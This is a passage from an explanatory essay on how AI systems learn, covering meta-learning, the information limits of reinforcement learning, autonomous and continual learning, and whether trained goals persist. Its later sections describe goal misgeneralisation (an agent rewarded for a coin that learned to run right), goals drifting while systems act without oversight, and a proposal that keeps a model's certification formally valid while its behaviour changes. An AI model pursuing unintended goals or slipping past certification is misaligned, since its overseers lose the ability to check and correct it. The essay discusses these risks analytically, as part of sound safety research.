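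This help can take up to 50 million guesses across all the organisms, and Hinton and Nowlan's argument depends on a guess using far fewer resources than producing a new organism. An organism must also recognise the right network when it finds it, or it wouldn't know when to stop guessing. Selection also weakens on the last few genes, since a few guesses are enough to set a few switches. Turney describes a later run of 500 generations in which the share of ?s kept falling but never reached zero.

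Hinton and Nowlan overstated how much their problem required learning. They said a population that couldn't learn never solved it, partly because mating would break up the right combination of genes whenever it appeared. But Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, calculated that a correct organism that mates with a random one has about a 1 in 19 chance of producing a correct offspring. It mates about 20 times, so it leaves slightly more than one correct offspring on average, and the combination can spread. In 14 of their 100 simulations without learning, the combination took over the whole population within 150 generations.

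The other 86 runs failed, so learning still made a large difference. A population without learning has to find the answer by chance before selection can favour it, and 150,000 organisms drawn at random would include the right one only about 13% of the time. The simulation also uses the kind of problem where learning helps most. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that the effect matters little if evolution can improve a design in small steps.

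### Training a network to learn

Meta-learning uses the two loops deliberately: an outer loop trains a system so that an inner loop learns well. In an influential early method, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept the episodes very short. Their method, MAML, looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. For each task, the inner loop changes the starting weights θ to

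θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

where L is the error on a handful of examples and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop measures the error of the changed weights θ′ on other examples from the same task. It then adjusts θ to reduce that error across many tasks.

MAML's starting weights might make the network a fast learner, or they might already contain such useful features that it has little left to learn. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested this by letting the inner loop change only the last layer of the network. In a standard test, the network sees one labelled picture from each of five unfamiliar classes and then has to sort new pictures. Ordinary MAML got 46.9% right, and the restricted version got 46.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. With five labelled pictures per class, the restriction reduced accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%.

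Most of the inner loop was therefore unnecessary. Raghu and colleagues removed it from training as well, and the simpler method nearly matched MAML on these picture tests while running 1.7 times as fast in training and 4.1 times as fast in use. The last layer still had to learn because each task assigned its classes to the outputs at random. The first output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, so the starting weights could not encode the assignment. The outer loop had built in whatever could be determined before a task began and left only the rest to be learned during the task, much as Byrnes later predicted with the textbook example.

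The result may depend on how similar the tasks are. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a variant, BOIL, that does the opposite, freezing the last layer so that the network has to change its features for each task. BOIL did better than both MAML and the simplified version when the new tasks came from a different domain, where existing features are less useful and the ability to learn new ones matters more.

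### Learned learning rules

MAML trains the starting weights but keeps a learning rule that people designed, gradient descent. In 2021 Byrnes wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that he knew of no leading one found by automatic search. Oh, Hessel and colleagues had already trained a learning rule on toy tasks in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). The rule also worked on Atari games, though they described its scores there only as "non-trivial".

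DiscoRL, a later system from Google DeepMind, went much further (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). It replaced the usual hand-written formula with a neural network that uses an agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should change. Many agents learn different games with the same network, and the outer loop adjusts the network so that they learn better. The resulting rule beat many human-designed ones and worked in kinds of environment that the search had not used. Searches that used more varied environments found stronger rules.

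DiscoRL's agents had very long lifetimes for such experiments, at 20 to 200 million steps each (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). The best rule from 57 Atari games took about 34.2 billion steps to find, enough for between about 170 and 1,700 lifetimes. With a single pass-or-fail score per lifetime, the outer loop would have had far too little information to train a neural network. Instead, it calculates how a small change in the rule would have altered the agents' updates and their later rewards, and it adjusts the rule while they are still learning. Evolution can't do this, because it has no access to the changes inside a brain. A long lifetime therefore limits an outer optimiser much less if the optimiser can track how the agent learns.

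Newer experiments suggest such rules still depend heavily on the tasks used to find them. Gaspard trained one on 16 randomly generated games, each only 128 steps long. New agents using the trained rule did better than agents using an untrained version on all 26 test games. But on all six games that people had designed, the agents using the trained rule scored below DQN, the Atari learner from 2015. Gaspard suggests that short games with frequent rewards offered too few examples of problems that require planning far ahead.

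Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested DiscoRL's released rule on agents whose partners were also learning, a setting the original search had not included. In a cooperative cooking game, these agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, against 2.99 for agents using a standard human-designed method. After short training on a navigation task, however, a DiscoRL agent's team improved, but the agent did worse than before when paired with its partner's original version.

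Another approach has language models rewrite the code of a learning algorithm. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had to train new agents to score each candidate algorithm, and fully testing 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours. Instead, every candidate got a short trial of 50,000 steps, the promising ones moved on to 200,000, and only the best five were trained for a million steps with three random starts each. This cut computing time about 15-fold. Short and long trials can both mislead, though. One program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on the same task with different random starts.

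Li and colleagues found programs that improved on their starting versions in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but the median gain was only 2.6% when the search started from stronger public code on nine of those tasks. The search can succeed with so few trials because the language model's extensive knowledge of learning algorithms makes its proposals far better than random changes. This process is close to the one Byrnes expected programmers to use, except that a model replaces the programmer.

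### Long reasoning as a two-level process

Today's reasoning models fit the fifth case fairly well. Pre-training supplies the stock of knowledge, and reinforcement learning then often scores only the end of a long chain of reasoning. The reasoning is a fast inner process in which the model can try an approach, find an error and build on an intermediate result without waiting for gradient descent, the slow outer process, to update its weights.

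A model that already knows algebra can attempt a hard problem in minutes, so developers can score millions of attempts in a training run. They can also reduce the textbook problem by choosing tasks whose answers the model can't have memorised, such as repairing unfamiliar code. Prior knowledge still helps, but the model has to find something out during the episode to succeed. Because its weights stay the same while it reasons, this doesn't show that it can keep building knowledge indefinitely, as the fifth case requires.

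Long episodes still provide little information for the compute they use. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares them with pre-training, in which the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, and Ord estimates that it learns about three bits per token. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives about three bits per token.

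A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information, however long the attempt is. Ord estimated that the first reasoning models produced reasoning chains of over 10,000 tokens, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. Software tasks that take a person an hour or two might need a million tokens of output, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on the longest tasks offers about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training does. He cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model training to run month-long projects would learn very slowly if it learned only one bit from each.

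These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Developers can award partial credit, but a model may extract only a few useful bits from it. Some bits are also worth far more than others. For example, whether a program works is nearly always relevant to a programmer, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment, which rarely matters.

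*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, centres on this last point. Millidge had at first agreed with Ord but was puzzled that reinforcement learning could noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which pre-training could never do. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that most of the information in pre-training concerns details that don't affect whether the model completes a task, while the very few bits in the final score all concern success.

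Millidge supports this with a comparison. Developers can train a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. This gives feedback on every token, as in pre-training, but works less well than rewarding the final result. If the amount of information mattered most, this method should work far better.

However, Millidge accepts Ord's count of the bits. A few well-aimed bits are enough only when the model is already close to success, and could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learns from examples similar to the target tasks. Otherwise nearly every attempt would fail, and the scores would carry almost no information, by the formula for H(p). DeepMind's earlier game-playing programs started without such training, which may be why they needed so much play to learn simple games.

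Both writers expect reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills. Ord predicts that later models will show fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pre-training grew. Scores in subjects that developers left out of reinforcement learning would be a better test of this prediction than famous proofs.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a related argument from OpenAI's published results. To match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing when it answers, developers typically need 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this comparison are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The shortage of information from each episode may not explain the pattern. If every episode were equally inefficient,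 each gain would require more computing by a fixed factor, but returns wouldn't diminish any faster as training grew. Returns would diminish faster if better models also needed longer episodes.

Developers may not need month-long training episodes to build a system that can work for a month. The agents that first proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean worked for 11 days, but a three-month training phase has room for only about eight consecutive runs of that length. So their ability to work that long almost certainly came mainly from pre-training, shorter episodes, and the tools and checks around them. If skills carry over this well, episode length limits what developers can train directly much more than it limits what their systems can do. The hardest skills to train would be those with no reliable early signs of success, such as choosing a research question that will still look worthwhile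 a year later.

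## Learning that continues without an outside trainer

A month-long training episode gives the outer optimiser one score at the end, but people who work for a month learn as they go, often with nobody to score them. Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, and they keep that knowledge, although nobody has taught them or marked their work.

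Byrnes uses the term "autonomous learning" for open-ended improvement by a system that produces, judges and accumulates its own ideas without new data from a trainer. In his view, a sharp left turn in AI would begin when general-purpose systems could learn this way.

### Producing, selecting and building

In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes divides learning without an outside trainer into three ingredients: producing ideas, selecting the better ones and building on those that survive. In evolution, mutation produces variety, survival selects, and new mutations add to the genes that earlier generations passed on. In a healthy science, researchers propose ideas and reject most of them, and the next generation learns from textbooks that leave out the rejected ones. Without selection, nonsense accumulates, as with the misleading AI-generated pictures that Byrnes says have flooded search results.

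AlphaZero has all three ingredients. It produces moves by playing itself, the rules of the game determine who won, and gradient descent stores the lessons in the weights. Training from random play took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and it passed the version of AlphaGo that beat the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016 after 30 hours. Once fully trained, it won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish and lost six.

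When Byrnes credits AlphaZero with autonomous learning, he treats the network, the training code and the rules of the game as one system, which needs nothing more from people once it is running. The locked-in mathematicians' whole learning system is in their heads.

People also learn without anything like the rules of chess to tell them who has won. The proof checker Lean can now do that for mathematical proofs, but people built almost all of mathematics before such software existed. Byrnes credits what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Unlike a proof checker, discernment also works in law, military strategy or running a business, and it improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. It is different from quickness. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of twentieth-century mathematics, remembered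 feeling clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if they were playing.

Byrnes considers the objection that people have made little progress in the very subjects that lack exact checks, such as moral philosophy and economics. He sees some truth in this but thinks it is far too strong. Most successful research uses both discernment and outside evidence.

In January 2025 Byrnes thought that public AI models could produce ideas and, to some extent, judge them, but that their judgements didn't accumulate. A model's corrections ended with the conversation, whereas a person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good. He added that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own.

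### How good the judge has to be

According to Pope, a system can learn autonomously only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, keep the ones it rates highly and train on them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 right. A judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so it keeps nine right answers and nine wrong ones. If the next model matches that ratio, it will be right half the time. Of its 100 answers, the judge will keep 45 right ones and five wrong ones, so 90% of the kept answers will be right. If the judge instead accepted half of the wrong answers, it would keep nine right and 45 wrong in the first round, and only about 17% would be right.

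Each round follows the same rule:

new odds of being right = old odds × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

| Round | Judge accepts 10% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 50% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% right | 10% right |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 90% | 26% |
| 3 | 99% | 39% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 54% |

The rule suggests that Pope's condition is stricter than necessary. Mowshowitz thinks a system needs only some ability to recognise useful outputs, and need not find recognising them easier than producing them. If the lenient judge filters the answers of a model that is already right 95% of the time, it judges only 88% of them correctly. The judge is therefore less reliable than the model, but 97% of the answers it accepts are right.

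All this assumes that the judge makes its mistakes at random. In the first example, the nine wrong answers might have got through because they shared a flaw that the judge couldn't detect. It would then accept every answer with that flaw in the next round too, and the model could stay at 50% however long the process went on. Pope similarly expects that in most subjects the judge's ratings will at some point drift away from real quality, and more rounds will stop helping. Board games are an extreme exception because the rules always determine the winner correctly.

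The table also covers one fixed set of questions. To move on to calculus, a model that gets 99% of its algebra right needs harder questions and a judge that can handle them. Pope allows that a model's judgement may improve along with its output. Byrnes considers this the most remarkable part of the human case and thinks Pope doesn't give it enough weight.

### One large advance or many small ones

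Byrnes has suggested that a fast takeoff could begin when somebody gets autonomous learning to work reliably in language models. AlphaZero, one of the first systems of its kind to work, went from random to superhuman play in days. An equivalent for language models would probably not be limited to one subject, so many abilities could improve together.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that autonomous learning offers no special advantage as long as developers have enough good text. If it needs more computing than ordinary training for the same gain, they will continue with ordinary training until the text runs out, and then accept the extra computing. Greenblatt guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that they could keep the computing needed below 100 times that of ordinary training, and perhaps get it down to about five times. He saw the lack of autonomous learning as one of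 many inefficiencies in current AI, and expected it to improve gradually like the rest.

Byrnes answered by imagining someone who has a week to think of a good AI experiment. They can read randomly selected AI papers at exactly one second per word, or they can spend the week as they like, following promising leads and rereading whatever confuses them. He argued that almost anyone would get much further with the second option, and that training a model to predict text is more like the first. Greenblatt agreed about people but thought that, for the AI systems of the time, most of the computing would still be best used for predicting text.

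Greenblatt agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI suddenly learned as efficiently as people do and also had a far better memory and far more time. At one token a second, ten trillion tokens would be about 317,000 years of experience. But he didn't expect that efficiency to arrive all at once, because developers already had weak versions of most of the techniques it would need.

AlphaZero is weaker evidence for a jump than its training curve suggests, because any successful run that starts from random play will climb steeply. Takeoff speed depends on how far a new system ends up above the previous one. AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program, which is a clear lead but tiny compared with the climb from random play. However, AlphaGo Zero was already superhuman, and a language model that learned autonomously for the first time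 would have no such predecessor.

By January 2025 Byrnes was betting on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years.

### Mathematics and code, where judging is exact

Twenty-two months after Byrnes's joke about the news, AI had gone far beyond the conjectures he had in mind. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

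Gains of this kind last, because a theorem that Lean has accepted stays accepted. They also compound, as the Fermat runs showed, though they build up in files rather than in the model's weights.

It is harder to know how far this success extends beyond mathematics. Lean can check a proof, or part of one, only after someone has written it out in full. Long before then, the agents must decide which half-formed ideas deserve days of work, and they could hardly have found such difficult proofs without some skill at this. However, mathematicians had considered the Riemann hypothesis important for more than 160 years, so no AI had to judge whether it was worth proving. A closer match to Byrnes's locked-in mathematicians would be a group of agents that chose its own questions for a month and developed concepts that other mathematicians wanted to use.

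Some systems already set their own exercises. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model both write programming problems and solve them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model must work out one of the three from the others. Software runs the programs and checks the answers. The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If s is the share of its own attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward is

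1 − s when s is between 0 and 1, and 0 when s is exactly 0 or 1.

The reward is 7/8 for a problem the model solves once in eight attempts, 1/8 for one it solves seven times, and zero for one it always or never solves. The problems therefore get harder as the model improves.

The gains carried over to mathematics, although the models had practised only on code. Two models with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, while models trained on programming problems chosen by experts gained 0.65 points on average. Larger models also improved more overall, by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

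These improvements last because they are in the weights, and they compound to some extent because a better solver makes harder problems worth setting. But the mathematics tests have definite answers, so a gain there is only weak evidence of a gain in law or business. A tedious calculation that the model often gets wrong also earns the same reward as a problem that teaches a useful method. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

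The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that even when developers can check a result exactly, they must also be able to repeat the task easily to train a model on it. A thousand agents can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would notice and block them. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, but this takes a lot of human work. Patel thinks this difficulty helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered.

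### Storing what a model learns in its weights

Training a neural network on something new can overwrite what it learned before, because the same weights store many things at once. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A library of proofs avoids this problem because it can grow without damaging what is already in it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares neural networks with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex changes more slowly.

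Continual learning is learning that goes on during use and leaves lasting changes. It would supply the accumulation that Byrnes found missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents one approach, called SEAL, in which a model writes its own study notes. The model reads a passage and writes several facts that follow from it. Gradient descent trains a copy of the model on these notes, and the copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning trains the model to write notes that lead to better answers. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

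| What the model studied | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Good notes on a passage helped the model a great deal, whereas rereading it barely helped. But the improvement slowed after only two rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round tested five sets of notes for each of 50 short passages. Each test took 30 to 45 seconds because it involved training a copy of the model, so a round took about two to three hours of testing.

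SEAL's model also got gradually worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it studied new ones. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each change for forgetting, then accepts it, rejects it or scales it down. The gate selects changes that cause little forgetting, whether or not they are true or useful. SEAL's changes were judged using questions and correct answers that people supplied with every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in front of it. That would help it learn from texts without an answer key, though a model that misread the passage might mark its own misreading as correct.

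*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model retains over a longer sequence of changes. The researchers taught a small model 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some test questions asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. When training just repeated each fact in two formats, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly.

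In a separate test, the model learned one fact and then ten more. How well it kept the first fact depended far more on how it learned the later facts than on how it learned the first. When the later facts came with varied examples, the model got 48% of questions about the first fact right if it had learned that fact by repetition, and 44% if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts were only repeated, the figures were 9% and 8%. So a developer can't protect a piece of knowledge by teaching it well once, because careless training afterwards can still make it unusable.

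The model retained much of what it seemed to have lost in some form. O'Neill and colleagues measured how likely it was to produce a sentence stating each fact. For repeated-statement facts on which the model now failed every question, it typically kept 69% of the increase from learning. This makes the problem look a little more tractable, since facts still in the weights might be recoverable. Still, 46% after 20 facts is far below what a human employee manages in a first week, and the lessons did not build on each other. Every fact also came from outside, so the experiment tested only whether a model could keep what it was given.

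Google researchers have tried to reduce forgetting by redesigning the network. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. A standard language model has roughly two speeds, since its short-term memory changes with the current text and its weights stay fixed. Nested Learning adds a range of speeds in between. One block of weights might change every hundred tokens, another every ten thousand, and a third every million.

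*Nested Learning* (2025) explains why this should help. When new material overwrites knowledge in a fast block, the slower blocks may still contain that knowledge. Training also links the blocks' starting states, so the knowledge can return to the fast block. Only a few blocks are due for a change at any moment, which keeps the extra computing modest. Whether the learning lasts depends on the version. In one, each faster block returns to its starting state when its stretch of text ends, so what it learned is lost unless a slower block has learned it too.

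Behrouz and Mirrokni built a test model called Hope, which did better than standard designs at predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding details in long documents. Hope can also change how it learns. Some of its memories store content, and others set how fast it learns and how much it retains. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted this part of the design to image recognition and found that the model became unstable when nothing limited its changes to itself, so the new version controls the size of each step.

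Nested Learning addresses how a system accumulates knowledge, but mostly not how it selects what to keep. Its model, Hope, builds on an earlier design that prioritises surprising information, and a false claim can be as surprising as a discovery. In subjects without exact checks, Hope would still need a way to tell the two apart.

### Learning on the job

Developers can keep an agent from forgetting earlier learning by freezing its weights and giving it a separate memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents that learn this way from feedback on their work. On 24 of its tasks, each tried four times, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without a memory and 22 of 96 with one. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 13 successes to 19. Most attempts on these tasks still failed, and on some tasks Sonnet did worse with the memory.

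Notes last as long as somebody keeps the files, and an agent can add to them without damaging its other abilities. Notes can build on earlier ones, as in the Fermat runs. They work in any subject where the agent gets some feedback, such as a customer's complaint, though a misleading complaint will make the notes misleading too. But the agent has to find the right note when it needs it, and notes don't improve its underlying skill.

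The optimists in Patel's essay expect very long context windows to make even this unnecessary. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. People often need six months in a job before they are useful, and a large enough window might hold all six months. At one token per second over eight-hour working days, that is only about 3.5 million tokens.

Byrnes doubts that having the text available is the same as having learned from it. He argues that no ten-minute presentation could give someone a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch, and that adding a roomful of that person's clones would not help. Greenblatt replied that developers can usually train a model on whatever it has worked out in its context, which moves the knowledge into the weights. Later experiments on forgetting suggest that this is possible, but that the model still forgets a lot when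 developers do it repeatedly.

Continual learning is already worthwhile in narrow industrial uses. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch will need maintenance. Bosch introduced 25 product configurations over five years and kept many of the old ones in production. Its machines produce so much sensor data that storing all of it and retraining from scratch is often impractical. Continual-learning methods reduced the cost measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included separate models for each configuration and ordinary retraining on new data, and the gains lasted as the product range grew. They don't compound in Byrnes's sense, though, because the model gets better at one kind of prediction and never uses it to invent anything. Its predictions can also be checked against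 whether the machines actually break down.

General-purpose models face another obstacle, which has little to do with forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in use is the loss of certification. Developers and customers run safety reviews, benchmarks and integration tests on one particular version of a model, and those results no longer apply once its weights change. The paper proposes confining every training change to a range that leaves the numbers stored in the released file the same. The certification would then formally still apply, but learning may change the behaviour that the tests were meant to check, and might shift the model's goals as well as its knowledge.

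Methods that update weights, extend memory or redesign the network each solve part of the accumulation problem, but none has produced a sudden rise in ability across many subjects. So far this fits Greenblatt's forecast better than it fits an abrupt breakthrough. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's later view, because a transition lasting a couple of years could also begin with partial successes.

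### Choosing what to learn from

The locked-in mathematicians also decide what to work on next, a choice that people mostly make for deployed AI. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a 2026 paper in which Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticise AI's dependence on engineers, who collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model when conditions change. A toddler, by contrast, switches between watching others and trying things out, and decides what to pay attention to.

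Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a system with three parts, but there is no working version yet. One part learns by observation, as language models do from text, but is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences. Another learns by acting, which reveals causes but takes a huge number of attempts. The third monitors both and controls when the system watches, when it acts and what it learns from. Absolute Zero's problem-setter does a little of what the third part would do, but only for programming exercises.

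One of Pope's routes to a fast takeoff is an AI that collects its own training data. It might, for example, run biological experiments in rapid succession and learn from the results far faster than human scientists do. On this view, the supply of new data would limit how quickly the AI could improve, and people could follow its progress by counting its experiments and training runs.

Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense". He compares data to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and published papers contain a great deal of useful data that nobody has analysed well. An AI with excellent discernment could therefore learn much more than one would expect from the number of experiments it runs.

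Another participant in Byrnes's exchange with Greenblatt gave an example that shows both limits. A human team needs a week to design an AI experiment that has a 50% chance of success. An AI needs an hour and has a 75% chance. But each experiment is a training run that takes three weeks. Working on one experiment at a time, the people complete three in 84 days and can expect 1.5 successes, while the AI completes four and can expect three successes. The AI designs experiments more than a hundred times faster, but succeeds only twice as often. If it could find the answer in published results, it would not have to wait the three weeks.

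## Whether trained goals last while a system runs alone

An AI that could learn for months without a trainer might become far more capable than its developers intended, and might also develop goals they didn't intend. While training continues, the outer optimiser can correct a system that pursues the wrong goal, provided the mistake affects its score. Once updates stop or become rare, people or other software have to make any corrections.

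Goals can fail to last for at least three reasons. First, training may have taught the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so both goals led to the same score. Second, the system may meet situations that differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. A rule that worked well in training may give bad results when the system has options that nobody considered. Third, the system may keep learning after training, and this may change its goals.

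These causes often combine. The coin agent learned the wrong goal in training, but the mistake became visible only when somebody moved the coin. The difference between the causes still matters, because better training can fix a wrongly learned goal but does nothing to stop later learning from changing a good one.

### Whether ability or alignment carries over better

Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that a system's skills will carry over to unfamiliar situations better than its good behaviour will. Yudkowsky's main reason, which *Sharp left turn discourse* quotes from a 2022 essay, is that contact with the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its unwanted goals.

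A system that learns by itself should keep getting better at predicting and planning, since bad predictions and bad plans fail. An unwanted goal doesn't make the system's plans fail, so failure doesn't correct it. Similarly, an engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will eventually see a bridge collapse, but a sound bridge stays up even if nobody wants it. Yudkowsky adds that there is roughly one right answer about how the world works, whereas a great many different goals fit the same training examples.

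The neighbours might stop the engineer, but only if they notice in time and have the power to act. The argument is therefore much stronger for a system that people rarely check than for one whose every result they judge.

Millidge argues the opposite, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. People usually find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, nearly everyone opposes causing a plague, though hardly anyone could design a virus that would cause one. Developers can therefore teach a model preferences about things that neither they nor the model can yet do, and the model will already have those preferences when it gains the ability. If the model is unsure, it can ask or choose the cautious option. Pope takes a similar view.

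Byrnes thinks the two sides are mostly addressing different questions. Millidge's argument is about how far a good motivation can guide a system that firmly has it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training produces a motivation firm enough to survive everything the system will later discover. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without caring about them, so a model's already extensive knowledge of human preferences doesn't show that it has such a motivation.

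### The story of Ev

Byrnes illustrates how a goal could end up different from what its designer intended with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of a person's genes that person and their relatives pass on. Fitness is relative, so she can't raise everyone's at once. She wants each person's fitness to be about as high as it can be while everyone else stays the same.

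Ev has no way to make people want genetic fitness itself, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and adds drives that should lead to the right behaviour. Pain keeps them from injury, and a liking for sweet food gets them to eat ripe fruit. She tests groups of people in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

The human brain has changed little since then, so Byrnes can leave out natural selection and still end up with modern people. Ev represents the programmers who build an AI, and her long absence represents a period in which AI systems reach conclusions and act on them without people understanding or approving the details.

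When Ev returns in 2025, human drives still work as she built them. The writer Kaj Sotala takes this as a sign that things have gone to plan, since people still like sugar and sex. But Ev would hardly have predicted how people now behave. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to change their appetite or attention. A taste for exploring, which once led people to learn about the land around them, now keeps some indoors playing video games.

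Byrnes sees these changes as part of a trend in which human culture finds ways to satisfy people's drives more and more directly, with less and less of the behaviour that the drives were there to produce. He accepts that not everyone wants this, and that most people don't want to take cocaine, however rewarding it would be. But he worries that AI companions may soon affect friendship and love as much as ice cream and soft drinks have affected eating.

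Evolution gave humans drives that were only stand-ins for fitness, so in one sense it trained them toward the wrong goal. This did little harm until their circumstances changed. Other species, such as wasps and trees, have also struggled when the climate cooled or a new species arrived, but humans change their own circumstances because they keep inventing options that evolution never tested. Byrnes expects any AI that becomes capable of autonomous learning to do the same.

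### Do people still serve genetic fitness?

Soares considers the human case a clear failure. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace disagree. In Byrnes's summary of their essays, they point out that humanity has not died out, most people still want children and many have them, and our descendants may one day settle other planets. A designer who wanted human genes to spread could be fairly pleased with more than eight billion people.

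The two sides measure success differently. Cannell and Grace are right if evolution's goal is a large human population. But its actual goal is for each person to pass on their genes about as well as they can, and modern people do badly at that. As Byrnes says, if men wanted genetic fitness, they would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

Falling birth rates make the first measure less reassuring too. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and most countries are now well below that. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and after ten generations the population would be about 3% of its original size. This might not happen, because natural selection would slowly make any inherited tendency to want more children more common. An AI with frozen weights has no similar correction unless its developers retrain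 it.

Byrnes declines to say whether Ev should be happy. Suppose future medicine replaces DNA with a similar molecule that never causes cancer. Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular, and her original design wouldn't show whether she did. The example also limits Millidge's argument, because developers can't teach a model a preference that people don't yet have. Few people have a firm opinion about replacing DNA, though nearly everyone has one about plagues.

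### Developers who don't leave

Developers need not be away for 100,000 years, as Ev was. They can test a model before release, inspect its internal workings and watch what it does. Byrnes agrees that this difference is important, but he has more confidence in supervision than in testing. This is because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and has direct access to his own mind, yet has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

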